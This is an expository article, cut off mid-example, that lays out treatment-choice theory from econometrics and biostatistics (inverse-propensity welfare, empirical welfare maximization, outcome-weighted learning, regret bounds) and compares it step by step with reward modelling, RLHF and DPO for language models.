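# Statistical policy learning from econometrics and medicine as a guide to learning from human ratings

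## Choosing treatments and training on human ratings: the two problems side by side

Statistical policy learning is the use of data on past decisions to find a good rule for future ones. In the standard case, some patients received a drug and others did not, doctors recorded how each fared, and the task is to work out who should get the drug from now on. The same mathematics applies to job training, home visits and cash transfers. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) lists "individualized treatment rules", "optimal treatment regimes" and "statistical treatment rules" as names for such a rule. A shorter name is *policy*, meaning a rule that maps what the decision-maker knows about a case to an action, or to probabilities of actions.

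Developers of large language models face a similar problem. A model can answer a prompt in many ways, people judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt corresponds to the patient, the answer to the treatment, and the judgement to the outcome. How much of the older theory applies to RLHF depends on how closely each pair matches.

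### The treatment problem

Let X stand for what a doctor knows about a patient before treatment, A for the treatment the patient receives (1 for the drug, 0 for none) and Y for the outcome, scored so that higher is better. Each patient has two *potential outcomes*, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, but we observe only one of them. Jerzy Neyman introduced this idea for randomised experiments, Donald Rubin extended it to non-randomised data, and James Robins extended it to treatments that vary over time, as Murphy recounts in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2003).

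A policy d gives treatment d(X) to a patient with characteristics X. Its *welfare* is the average outcome if the whole population followed it:

V(d) = E[ Y(d(X)) ]

Here E means the population average. Nobody can compute it directly, because the outcome under d(X) is missing for every patient who received a different treatment.

Randomisation fills the gap. The designers of a trial choose the *propensity* e(a | x), the probability that a patient with characteristics x gets treatment a. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, set out the assumptions that the argument needs:

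- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome is the potential outcome of the treatment that the patient actually got.
- **No interference.** One patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Vaccination against an infectious disease can violate this.
- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. A randomised trial guarantees this; hospital records do not.
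- **Overlap**, also called positivity. Wang and Tom require that every admissible treatment had a positive probability for every kind of patient. Murphy asks for less, namely that the treatments a given policy would choose can occur in the data, and leaves all other policies out of the search.

Under these assumptions, welfare becomes an average of things that the trial did record:

V(d) = E[ Y · 1{A = d(X)} / e(A | X) ]

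The term 1{A = d(X)} equals 1 when the patient's treatment agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise. The identity can be checked first among patients with the same characteristics x. By consistency, those who got d(x) have Y = Y(d(x)). Since treatment is unrelated to potential outcomes among patients with characteristics x, their average of Y · 1{A = d(x)} is their average of Y(d(x)) multiplied by the share who got d(x). Dividing by that share, which is the propensity, leaves the average of Y(d(x)), and averaging over all x gives V(d). Overlap is needed because the division requires a nonzero propensity.

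In an invented trial with six patients, severe cases get the drug with probability 2/3 and mild cases with probability 1/3. The policy under study gives the drug only to severe cases.

| Patient | X | A | Propensity of A | Y | Agrees with policy? | Y / propensity, if it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | severe | drug | 2/3 | 6 | yes | 9 |
| 2 | severe | drug | 2/3 | 8 | yes | 12 |
| 3 | severe | none | 1/3 | 3 | no | 0 |
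| 4 | mild | drug | 1/3 | 5 | no | 0 |
| 5 | mild | none | 2/3 | 7 | yes | 10.5 |
| 6 | mild | none | 2/3 | 9 | yes | 13.5 |

The last column adds up to 45, so the estimated welfare is 45/6 = 7.5. The same calculation gives 6 for treating everyone and 5.5 for treating nobody. The three treated patients and the three untreated patients both have a raw average of 6.33, so comparing raw averages would make the drug appear to have no effect. The weights correct for this because they account for the treated group being mostly severe cases, who do badly without the drug.

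These rows are tidier than real data because the treated shares match the propensities exactly. In a real sample, the estimate is right only on average over repeated trials, and a small propensity can put a lot of weight on one person. Here, patient 4 alone contributes 15 of the 36 points behind the estimate for treating everyone.

*A General Theory of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Wang, 2026) and *Contrast weighted learning for robust optimal treatment rule estimation* also write welfare as E[Y | A = d(X)], the plain average among patients whose treatment agreed with the policy. This shorthand is correct if the chance of agreement is the same for every kind of patient, as in a trial that splits everyone evenly. In the table, it gives 6.33 instead of the correct 6 for the policy of treating everyone.

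A policy may also choose at random. If π(a | x) is its probability of choosing a, then π(A | X) replaces the indicator:

V(π) = E[ Y · π(A | X) / e(A | X) ]

Language models need this version, because they draw their responses from a probability distribution.

### Where the methods come from

In economics the starting point is Manski's *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), which considers a planner who has data from a randomised experiment and wants the highest average welfare. Manski says the interest in this problem grew out of work in the 1990s on cases where even perfect knowledge of everything observable would not settle which treatment is better on average. He studies rules that give each group of people whichever treatment did best for that group in the experiment. Finer groups allow better tailoring but leave less data on each, and he weighs the two by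 their effect on regret, the welfare lost by not choosing the best policy. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) traces a line of research from this paper to the "empirical welfare maximization" of Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), which estimates welfare by inverse-propensity weighting.

Biostatisticians came to the problem by studying treatments that change as the patient changes. Murphy's motivating case was Fast Track, a programme to prevent conduct disorders in children. Each semester a counsellor filled in a six-item questionnaire on how well the family was functioning. Families scoring 8 or less got 16 home visits in the next semester, those scoring 9 to 16 got 8, and the rest got 4. The programme's designers had set these thresholds with very little guidance, and Murphy aimed to estimate good ones from data. *Demystifying Optimal Dynamic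 Treatment Regimes* shows that Murphy's model is a special case of an approach Robins published in 2004.

A separate line of research in biostatistics treats the choice of treatment as classification. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues proved in *Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules Using Outcome Weighted Learning* (2012) that finding the best policy is equivalent to predicting which treatment each patient got, with each patient weighted in proportion to the outcome. They tried the method on chronic depression data.

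These communities study the same problem with much of the same mathematics, but they don't always read the same literature. Opocher (2026) reviews the econometric work in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, leaves out biostatistics and computer science, and says that reconciling the branches would be very valuable.

Wang and Tom divide the methods from biostatistics into indirect and direct ones, a distinction that is also useful for language models. An indirect method fits a model of the outcome given the patient and the treatment, then picks the treatment with the best predicted outcome. A direct method, such as outcome-weighted learning, estimates V(d) itself and searches a class of policies for the one that maximizes it.

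### Learning from ratings

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey the training of language models for an audience of statisticians. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, gave the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the rater preferred this answer. Training data consist of many such records: a prompt x, two responses a and b, and a choice. (Most papers write y for a response; a keeps the parallel with treatments visible.)

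*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. The resulting model generates the pairs of answers that raters compare and later serves as the *reference policy*, written ref(a | x) below.

To get from choices to numbers, developers mostly use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, a) and that only the difference in rewards affects the choice:

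P(a beats b | x) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can't determine the overall level of reward.

The *reward model* is an estimate of r. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ). Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. A mid-sized model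 such as LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features.

Next comes the policy. Simply maximising the predicted reward works badly, because the reward model is accurate only for the sort of text it was fitted on, and a policy free to go anywhere can end up exploiting its errors. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise E[ r(x, a) ] − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log( π(a | x) / ref(a | x) ). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

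This problem has an exact solution:

π*(a | x) = ref(a | x) · exp( r(x, a) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. For a single prompt, the objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π*, so π* is the unique maximizer.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the solution gives them probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With β = 0.5, it gives them 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. A smaller β penalizes departures from the reference less, so the policy comes closer to always choosing the response with the highest reward.

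For real text, nobody can sum over all responses to find Z(x). Developers usually approach the solution by reinforcement learning: the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) nudges the probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Solving the formula for the reward gives

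r(x, a) = β · log( π*(a | x) / ref(a | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels out of the difference in their rewards. This leaves a Bradley-Terry model whose only unknown is the policy, and developers can fit it to the choices in one step, without a separate reward model. In the example with β = 1, the log-ratios of the third and first responses are 1.23 and −0.77, and their difference of 2 equals the difference in reward.

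Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO in experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO still assumes the Bradley-Terry model and a single scale of reward. Liu and colleagues judge that a separate reward model can do better than DPO when there are few ratings or the assumptions are wrong.

Biostatisticians would call the two-step pipeline an indirect method, because it models the outcome first and then derives the policy. DPO only superficially resembles a direct method such as outcome-weighted learning, which maximises an estimate of welfare. DPO instead maximises the likelihood of the raters' choices, so it is a regression with the policy as its parameter.

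### Matching the parts

Liu and colleagues give statisticians a short glossary in which a prompt is a covariate, a preference label is a comparison outcome that reflects a hidden utility, and the KL penalty is a form of regularisation. The table below adds the causal terms.

| Choosing treatments | Learning from ratings | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Patient characteristics X | Prompt x | Well |
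| Treatment A, often one of two | Response a, one of a vast number of texts | Loosely |
| Policy d | Language model π | Well, with random choice |
| Propensity | Probability that the data-collecting model gave to the response | Well, if the developer sampled the responses and kept that model |
| Overlap | The trained model favours only responses that the data-collecting model produced often enough | Loosely: the KL penalty encourages this but does not ensure it |
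| Outcome Y, measured after treatment | A rater's choice between two responses | Loosely |
| Model of the outcome | Reward model r(x, a) | Partly: only differences in reward have meaning |
| Welfare V(d) | Average reward, or rate of wins against a reference | Loosely |
| Patient, who takes the treatment and feels the effect | User, while the rater is often someone else | Loosely |

The most immediate problem is the number of possible actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 pieces. In the six-patient trial, four people got the treatment that the policy recommended, but in a set of rated responses, hardly any long text will match what a new model would write. The identity still holds, but the estimate depends on a few enormous weights. A useful estimate has to rely on the assumption that similar texts deserve similar ratings, which is built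 into a reward model.

Overlap suffers for the same reason. The KL penalty protects overlap only in the narrow sense that the solution π* gives no probability to a response the reference policy would never produce. It does not keep propensities safely above zero. If rewards span a range of 2, a response can become up to exp(2/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, which is a factor of about 55 for β = 0.5 and 485 million for β = 0.1.

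Outcomes raise a different difficulty, because a depression score describes the patient some weeks after treatment, whereas a rating describes an impression of a text, usually before anyone has acted on it. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) when the material is complex. The rating interface also affects what is recorded. Some interfaces let raters declare a tie, while an early one at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale that made raters favour one response. Most developers then reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards how strong the preference was.

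The people who will use a chatbot may also be missing from its rating data. In a trial, the patient who takes the drug also supplies the outcome. Many raters, however, are paid workers following a developer's instructions. Lambert lists as open questions whether their labels transfer to end users and whether they apply the instructions or their own values. Ratings are closer to trial data when a chatbot shows a user two answers to their own question and records which one they choose. Even then, the basic Bradley-Terry model treats all raters as having the same preferences.

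One result, the inverse-propensity identity, carries over intact. Suppose both responses in a pair come from the reference policy, and let Y be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The identity then gives the rate at which a new model's responses would beat the reference policy's, as judged by the same raters on the same mix of prompts. It requires known propensities and overlap, but not a Bradley-Terry model. This win rate measures welfare only if raters' choices track users' benefit. Randomising the responses does not ensure that they do, and how far the whole analogy can go depends on this assumption.

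### Human ratings in current training

Human ratings are now one source of feedback among several. The RLHF Book, Lambert's online textbook, places RLHF at the centre of preference fine-tuning, the stage that shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. For mathematics and code, developers use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs the tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes another option for open-ended tasks, in which a language model grades each response against a written list of criteria. This method depends heavily on the quality of the grader.

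Language models are also used in place of human raters in ordinary comparisons. Manning, which publishes the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says AI-generated data is increasingly replacing human annotation. The book says many new teams use no human data, partly because, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Liu and colleagues report that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost, but that many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor.

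A checkable reward brings the problem closer to a trial with a measured outcome, though it is still hard to find good responses when few attempts succeed. Liu and colleagues call such rewards complementary to RLHF, since a program that checks a proof does not measure tone, safety or helpfulness. An AI judge, by contrast, moves the data a step further from the user, because its verdict is a prediction of what a human rater would have chosen. In the treatment problem, this would be like replacing the patient's recovery with a prediction of the doctor's opinion of it.

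## Maximizing estimated welfare over a set of allowed rules

A government that runs a job-training programme cannot always adopt the rule that performs best in its data. It usually may not select people by race or sex, and applicants need a rule they can understand. *Who Should Be Treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2018) proposed *empirical welfare maximization* (EWM) for such cases. The government starts with a set of allowed rules, called the policy class. It estimates the welfare of each rule from trial data, using the inverse-propensity formula, and adopts the rule with the highest estimate.

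Suppose half of a population is young and half is old. The average outcome for the young is 6 with treatment and 4 without. For the old it is 3 with treatment and 5 without.

| Policy | Young | Old | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Treat no one | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Treat only the young | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Treat only the old | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

If the class contains all four policies, the best choice is to treat only the young. If the law forbids using age, only the first two policies remain. Regret within that class is zero whichever the planner picks, but the population is still 1 point worse off than if only the young were treated. This loss is the *approximation error* of the class.

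A finite sample adds *estimation error*. Suppose that, by chance, the treated old people in the trial average 5.2 instead of 3. Treating everyone then has an estimated welfare of 5.6, compared with 5.5 for treating only the young. The planner treats everyone, gets an actual welfare of 4.5, and has a regret of 1. A larger class lowers the approximation error, but it also contains more policies that could look best only by chance.

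### Minimax regret and the size of subgroups

Since a learned policy depends on the sample, Manski judged methods by their average regret over repeated samples. This average also depends on the true treatment effects, which the planner doesn't know. Under the *minimax-regret* criterion, the planner therefore chooses the method with the smallest worst-case average regret across the states of the world they consider possible.

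Manski's lecture slides, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, apply several criteria to the choice between a new treatment and an old one with a known success rate. A planner who maximises the lowest possible welfare never adopts the new treatment, whatever the trial finds, because the new treatment might be worse. Minimising the maximum regret roughly amounts to adopting whichever treatment has the higher observed success rate. Significance tests are much more cautious about adopting the new treatment. Opocher reports a calculation that a test at the 5% level suits a planner who weighs the regret from wrongly adopting a treatment about 102 times as heavily as the regret from wrongly rejecting one.

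For Manski's rule of giving each subgroup whichever treatment did better in it, worst-case regret with outcomes between 0 and 1 is at most

½ · e^(−1/2) · Σ P(x) · √( 1/N₁(x) + 1/N₀(x) )

Here P(x) is the share of group x in the population, and N₁(x) and N₀(x) are the numbers of treated and untreated subjects from that group. Merging groups makes the counts larger but adds approximation error. With two equal groups, merging can reduce average welfare by as much as 0.5, when treatment changes the outcome from 0 to 1 for everyone in one group and from 1 to 0 for everyone in the other. If the trial has one treated and one untreated subject in each group, the formula gives 0.43. By this criterion, four subjects are enough to justify separate decisions for the two groups.

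That is hard to accept, and Jörg Stoye showed in 2009 that the exact solution is even more extreme. If effects can differ between groups in any way, the minimax-regret solution never pools data across groups. With a continuous characteristic such as exact income, almost no two people share a value, so the solution is to ignore the data and treat each person with probability 1/2. Stoye objected that medical researchers would hardly disregard everything learned from white patients when treating black patients.

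*Treatment choice with many covariate values* (Tetenov, 2017) gives two ways to change this result. A planner can assume a limit on how much effects vary between people, or can restrict the set of policies and measure regret against the best policy in that set. EWM starts with a restricted set.

### The regret bound

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, the working-paper version, give the full proof of the main result. On top of no unmeasured confounding and known propensities, they assume that outcomes lie in a range of length M and that every propensity is between κ and 1 − κ. With n people in the sample,

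average regret ≤ C · (M/κ) · √(v/n)

for every distribution that meets these conditions. C is a universal constant, and v is the *VC dimension* of the policy class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of people, for some choice of people, whom the class can split into treated and untreated in every possible way. The class "treat everyone above age t" has v = 1, since no threshold treats only the younger of two people. Rules that compare a weighted sum of d characteristics with a threshold have v = d + 1.

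The proof starts from the fact that EWM picks the highest estimate. Let b be the best policy in the class, c the chosen one, and V̂ estimated welfare. Since V̂(c) is at least V̂(b),

V(b) − V(c) ≤ [ V(b) − V̂(b) ] + [ V̂(c) − V(c) ]

Regret is therefore at most twice the largest estimation error for any policy in the class. For a single policy, this error is of order (M/κ)/√n, because each person's term in the average is at most M/(2κ) in absolute value. The factor √v comes from searching through many policies. The infinitely many age thresholds split ten people of different ages in only 11 of the 1,024 conceivable ways. In general, the number of splits grows roughly like n^v instead of 2^n, which limits the largest error.

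No method has a better worst-case rate, as an example with v equally common types of people shows. The class of rules can treat any combination of types, and treatment either helps or harms each type by an amount γ, with the sign set by a coin flip. The sample contains about n/v people of each type, too few to identify the sign reliably if γ is around M√(v/n). Every method then gets a fixed share of the types wrong and loses about γ on each. Kitagawa and Tetenov's exact calculation gives a worst-case regret of at least 0.03 · M√(v/n) if n is at least 16v. This lower bound does not contain κ, so it does not settle whether the factor 1/κ is unavoidable.

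The rate at which regret falls improves from n^(−1/2) to n^(−2/3) if the class contains the best unrestricted policy and effects near zero are not unusually common. The rate approaches 1/n if hardly anyone has an effect near zero. With observational data, the guaranteed rate can be slower because the planner has to estimate the propensities or the outcomes.

The bound describes how regret scales. Four times as much data halves the worst-case bound, and a class with four times the VC dimension doubles it. The bound's numerical value is of little use. If the one unspecified constant in the proof equals 1, C is about 78. For v = 10, n = 10,000 and an evenly split trial, the bound is then about 5M, although regret can never exceed M. Athey and Wager's doubly robust scores improve the constant.

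### The job-training application

Kitagawa and Tetenov applied EWM to data from the National Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) Study, which covered 11,204 adults aged 22 or over. A lottery made two thirds of them eligible for 18 months of training, job-search assistance and other services. The outcome was earnings over the following 30 months. The programme cost an average of $774 per person assigned to it. The policies could use only a person's years of education and previous year's earnings, both of which officials can generally verify.

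They searched over quadrant rules, which set one cut-off for education and one for earnings, and linear rules, which put a threshold on a weighted sum of the two. For comparison, they fitted regressions of earnings and evaluated the rule of treating everyone with a positive predicted effect. The table gives estimated gains per member of the population relative to treating no one, with 95% confidence intervals where reported.

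| Rule | Share treated, ignoring cost | Gain | Share treated, counting cost | Gain net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100% | $1,157 (513 to 1,801) | 100% | $385 (−259 to 1,028) |
| EWM, quadrant | 93% | $1,277 (519 to 2,034) | 83% | $687 (−71 to 1,445) |
| EWM, linear | 90% | $1,408 (592 to 2,225) | 90% | $712 (−107 to 1,532) |
| Linear regression | 100% | $1,157 | 96% | $466 |
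| Flexible (kernel) regression | 82% | $1,867 | 69% | $1,257 |

The EWM rules have higher estimates than treating everyone, but the intervals overlap heavily and include zero once the cost of treatment is included. Flexible regression has the highest estimates, but its rule was chosen and scored on the same data, which inflates the estimates for flexible methods. Its patchy map of who gets treated would also be hard to turn into public policy.

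Linear regression predicts larger benefits for people with higher previous earnings, while the linear EWM rule favours those with lower earnings. In large samples, both methods produce the same policy if the true effect is linear, but otherwise only EWM is guaranteed to approach the best linear rule.

Even so, the data don't establish whether treatment should favor people with high or low previous earnings. *Stochastic treatment choice with empirical welfare updating* (Kitagawa, Lopez and Rowley, 2023) spreads probability over many linear rules for the same study, giving more weight to rules with higher estimated welfare. The resulting policy is more likely to treat people with high previous earnings, the opposite of the single best linear rule. Evidently, rules that treat quite different people can have similar estimated welfare, and readers can't see this if only the best rule is reported.

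Adding the same number to every outcome should not affect the choice of policy, but in a finite sample it can, because the inverse-propensity weights of the people whose treatment matches the policy's choice don't add up to exactly n. Kitagawa and Tetenov therefore subtract the sample mean from all outcomes first. Rewards fitted to comparisons include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so they need a similar correction before being used in this formula.

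### Choosing the size of the class

Kitagawa and Tetenov take the class of allowed rules as given. In *Model Selection for Treatment Choice*, Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan (2018) let the planner choose among several classes, such as threshold rules that use no characteristics, one, or two. Their method, *penalized welfare maximization*, runs EWM in each class, subtracts a penalty for overfitting from the estimated welfare of the policy EWM selects, and keeps the policy with the highest result. In the example with young and old people, allowing rules to use age raises estimated welfare from 4.5 to 5.5 if the sample is accurate, so the method chooses the larger class unless its penalty is more than 1 point higher.

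One of their penalties measures how much welfare a class of policies can appear to gain from noise alone. Each person in the trial has an estimated effect, which is Y/e for the treated and −Y/(1 − e) for the untreated, where e is the probability of treatment. The planner multiplies these effects by random signs and finds the policy in the class that then looks best. The penalty is twice that policy's apparent gain, averaged over many draws of the signs. A class that does well on noise will also overfit real data. This penalty takes a lot of computing, and a simpler one compares performance on a held-out part of the sample. Neither penalty requires the planner to know v.

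Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan prove that average regret, now measured against the best policy in the largest class, is at most

min over classes k of [ average penalty + approximation error + √(k/n) ] + constant/√n

The method thus does nearly as well as it would if the best balance were known in advance. Stoye's result still applies, however, so for classes of infinite VC dimension and continuous characteristics, this guarantee requires an extra assumption about how quickly the smaller classes approximate the large one.

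### Welfare maximization as a restricted regression

The JTPA comparison makes EWM and effect estimation look like rival approaches. Kato (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Empirical Welfare Maximization and Conditional Average Treatment Effect*, proves that EWM is itself a least-squares regression of the estimated effects, provided that the prediction g can only be +1 (treat) or −1 (don't treat). For an estimated effect t, the squared error is

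(t − g)² = t² − 2gt + g²

The first term doesn't depend on the policy and g² is always 1, so the policy with the smallest squared error has the largest sum of g · t, and therefore the highest estimated welfare. In the example, the effect is +2 for the young and −2 for the old. Treating only the young gives a total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, treating everyone or no one gives 10, and treating only the old gives 18. Ranking these policies by estimated welfare gives the same order.

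This result depends on restricting the regression's predictions to +1 or −1. Such a regression does not estimate the size of anyone's effect, and ordinary regressions, such as those in the JTPA table, don't have this restriction. For policies that treat with some probability p, g = 2p − 1 can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and g² no longer drops out. Minimizing squared error then corresponds to maximizing welfare minus a penalty that grows as p moves away from 1/2. With the plain squared error above and no limits on the class of policies, a group with an effect of 0.5 gets treatment with probability 0.75, although treating the whole group would be better.

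The regression doesn't make the search easy either. In the section on computation, Kato presents least squares as a way to avoid a search that is infeasible for many classes of rules, but acknowledges in the abstract and conclusion that the difficulty generally remains. The difficulty must remain because an exact solution to one problem is an exact solution to the other.

The identity gives no reason to regard fitting a reward model in RLHF as welfare maximization, because reward models use a logistic likelihood instead of squared error and their predictions are not limited to two values.

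### Applying the theory to language models

Regret can be defined for a language model once the developer fixes a mix of prompts and a group of raters. If welfare is the win rate against the reference policy, regret is the difference in win rate between the best policy in the class and the learned policy.

The distinction between approximation and estimation error also applies to learning from ratings, and it helps a developer decide what to fix. More ratings reduce estimation error, while a more capable network or a weaker KL penalty reduces approximation error. Training adds another source of loss, because the proof for EWM relies on an exact search, which gradient-based training does not guarantee. If the trained model's estimated welfare is δ below the best in the class, the same inequality holds with δ added to the right-hand side.

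The bound is uninformative for language models, because it is useful only when the class of rules is small relative to the data. With v = 10 and n = 10,000, √(v/n) is 0.032. If v is of the order of a language model's parameter count, say 10⁹, and there are 10⁶ ratings, √(v/n) is 31.6. Even with C = 1 and κ = 1/2, the bound on regret would then be about 63M, although regret can't exceed M. For long texts κ is also tiny, which makes the bound even larger.

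A better proof would not help without further assumptions. Suppose there are a billion equally common prompts with two possible responses each, a coin flip decides which response is better, and the class allows every combination of choices. A million ratings cover at most 0.1% of the prompts, and on the rest any method is right half the time on average. Real prompts resemble one another, and a pretrained model already represents much of that resemblance. Alignment therefore depends on the other way to avoid Stoye's result, which is to assume something about how judgements vary between similar cases. EWM was appealing for public policy because it did not need such an assumption.

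Three more specific assumptions do lead to informative numbers.

*Fixed features.* A developer can freeze the network, learn only a weighted sum of its 4,096 features, and use this score to pick the better of two sampled responses. The estimated welfare of this rule is the share of recorded comparisons in which it picks the winner, which is the accuracy of a reward model. Propensities are unnecessary because each comparison shows what would have happened under either choice. The VC dimension is 4,096, and with a million comparisons √(v/n) is 0.064. This is valid only if the features do not come from the same ratings. The class may have a large approximation error if the features miss something that raters care about, and the result covers only choices between responses like those in the data, not the text that a retrained model would write.

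*A prior over policies.* Kitagawa and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes approach. The planner puts a probability distribution on policies before seeing the data, shifts it towards those with high estimated welfare, and draws a policy from the new distribution. They prove that regret falls at the rate ln(n)/√n for their practical version of the method. In bounds of this type, the KL divergence K between the new distribution and the prior replaces v. For win rates, the usual bound on the estimation error is about √(K/(2n)), apart from logarithmic terms. If K is 10,000 and n is a million, the bound is about 0.07, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

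The updated distribution is the prior multiplied by an exponential function of estimated welfare, which is the same form as the RLHF solution π*. But this distribution is over whole policies, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF compares distributions over responses to a prompt. A model could shift slightly towards one response on each of the billion prompts above and keep the RLHF penalty small, even though describing the model would mean specifying a billion separate choices. The RLHF penalty therefore doesn't provide this guarantee.

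Developers often save several versions of a model during training and have to choose one. Suppose there are 20 versions, and raters compare 1,000 fresh responses from each with responses from the reference policy. If developers choose the version with the highest observed win rate, its true win rate will on average be at most √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, below that of the best version. This follows from a standard inequality that Kitagawa and Tetenov also use in their proof. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and it doesn't involve propensities because every version produces its own responses. The ratings must be new, because those used in training would favour whichever version had overfitted them most.

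## Turning outcomes into weights for a classifier

Empirical welfare maximization searches a policy class for the policy with the highest estimated welfare. The estimate jumps whenever a change in the policy switches someone's treatment, so methods that improve the policy in small steps get stuck, and with many characteristics an exact search soon becomes infeasible. Zhao and colleagues' outcome-weighted learning replaces this search with a classification problem that fast algorithms can solve.

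### From welfare to weighted errors

Write A = +1 for the drug and A = −1 for no drug. Every patient's treatment either agrees or disagrees with a policy d, so the average of Y/e splits into two parts:

E[ Y / e(A | X) ] = E[ Y · 1{A = d(X)} / e(A | X) ] + E[ Y · 1{A ≠ d(X)} / e(A | X) ]

The left side equals E[Y(1)] + E[Y(−1)], which doesn't depend on the policy. The part with A = d(X) is the welfare V(d). Maximizing welfare therefore means minimizing the part with A ≠ d(X). That part is the weighted error of a classifier that predicts which treatment each patient got, where each patient has weight Y/e.

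In the six-patient trial, the policy of treating only severe cases disagrees with the labels of patients 3 and 4, whose weights are 9 and 15. Its weighted error is therefore (9 + 15)/6 = 4, and its estimated welfare is 7.5, for a sum of 11.5. The policy of treating everyone has a weighted error of 5.5 and an estimated welfare of 6, which also add up to 11.5.

A classifier can learn which treatment to recommend by predicting treatments that were assigned at random. *Precision Medicine* (Kosorok, Freeman and Leete, 2021) explains why this works. Among similar patients, some received each treatment, so any recommendation misclassifies someone. Errors on patients who fared badly get the least weight, so the classifier learns to recommend the treatments received by those who did well.

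### Replacing the step with a slope

In practice the classifier computes a score f(X) and recommends the drug if the score is positive. The *0-1 loss* charges 1 for a wrong sign and 0 for a right one. Minimizing it is computationally hard in general, because the loss is flat except for a jump at zero. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − A·f(X)), which falls steadily as the score moves in the right direction. They minimized

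(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ / eᵢ) · max(0, 1 − Aᵢ f(Xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖²

where λ‖f‖² penalizes complicated score functions. This is a weighted support vector machine, a standard classifier. If no outcome is negative, the objective is convex, so it has no false minima.

A substitute of this kind is called a *surrogate loss*, and it is useful only if minimizing it leads to the right policy. Consider patients with the same characteristics x, and let μ₁ and μ₋₁ be their average outcomes with and without the drug, both positive. For scores between −1 and 1, their average hinge loss is

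μ₁(1 − f) + μ₋₁(1 + f) = μ₁ + μ₋₁ − (μ₁ − μ₋₁)·f

This loss is lowest at f = 1 if the drug is better and at f = −1 if it is worse, and scores outside the range from −1 to 1 only increase it. The sign of the ideal score therefore gives the best treatment for every x, a property called *Fisher consistency*. This property assumes unlimited data and a free choice of f, so it guarantees nothing about a small trial.

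Wang shows that, with two treatments, a loss is Fisher consistent for outcome-weighted learning exactly when it is Fisher consistent for ordinary classification. A convex loss is Fisher consistent if and only if it has a negative slope at zero. Besides the hinge loss, this condition holds for the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−A·f)) and the exponential loss exp(−A·f).

The losses give different bounds on regret. With the hinge loss, regret is at most the excess loss, the amount by which the average loss exceeds its minimum. For the logistic loss, *Augmented Outcome-weighted Learning for Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Zhou and Kosorok, 2017) proves only that regret is at most √(8M × excess loss), where M bounds the average weight. If M is 10 and the excess loss is 0.01, the bound is 0.01 for the hinge loss and about 0.89 for the logistic loss.

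Wang also proves that the excess loss falls at the rate n^(−1/2) for a broad range of convex losses if the ideal score function is smooth enough. The hinge loss rarely meets that condition, because its ideal score jumps from −1 to 1 where the best treatment changes. The logistic loss can meet it, but its regret bound depends on the square root of the excess loss, so the bound shrinks only at the rate n^(−1/4).

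### The effect of adding a constant

Suppose five similar patients take part in a trial that gives the drug with probability 1/2, and by chance only two get it. Their outcomes are 6 and 4, while the three untreated patients have outcomes of 3, 2 and 1. Each weight is twice the outcome.

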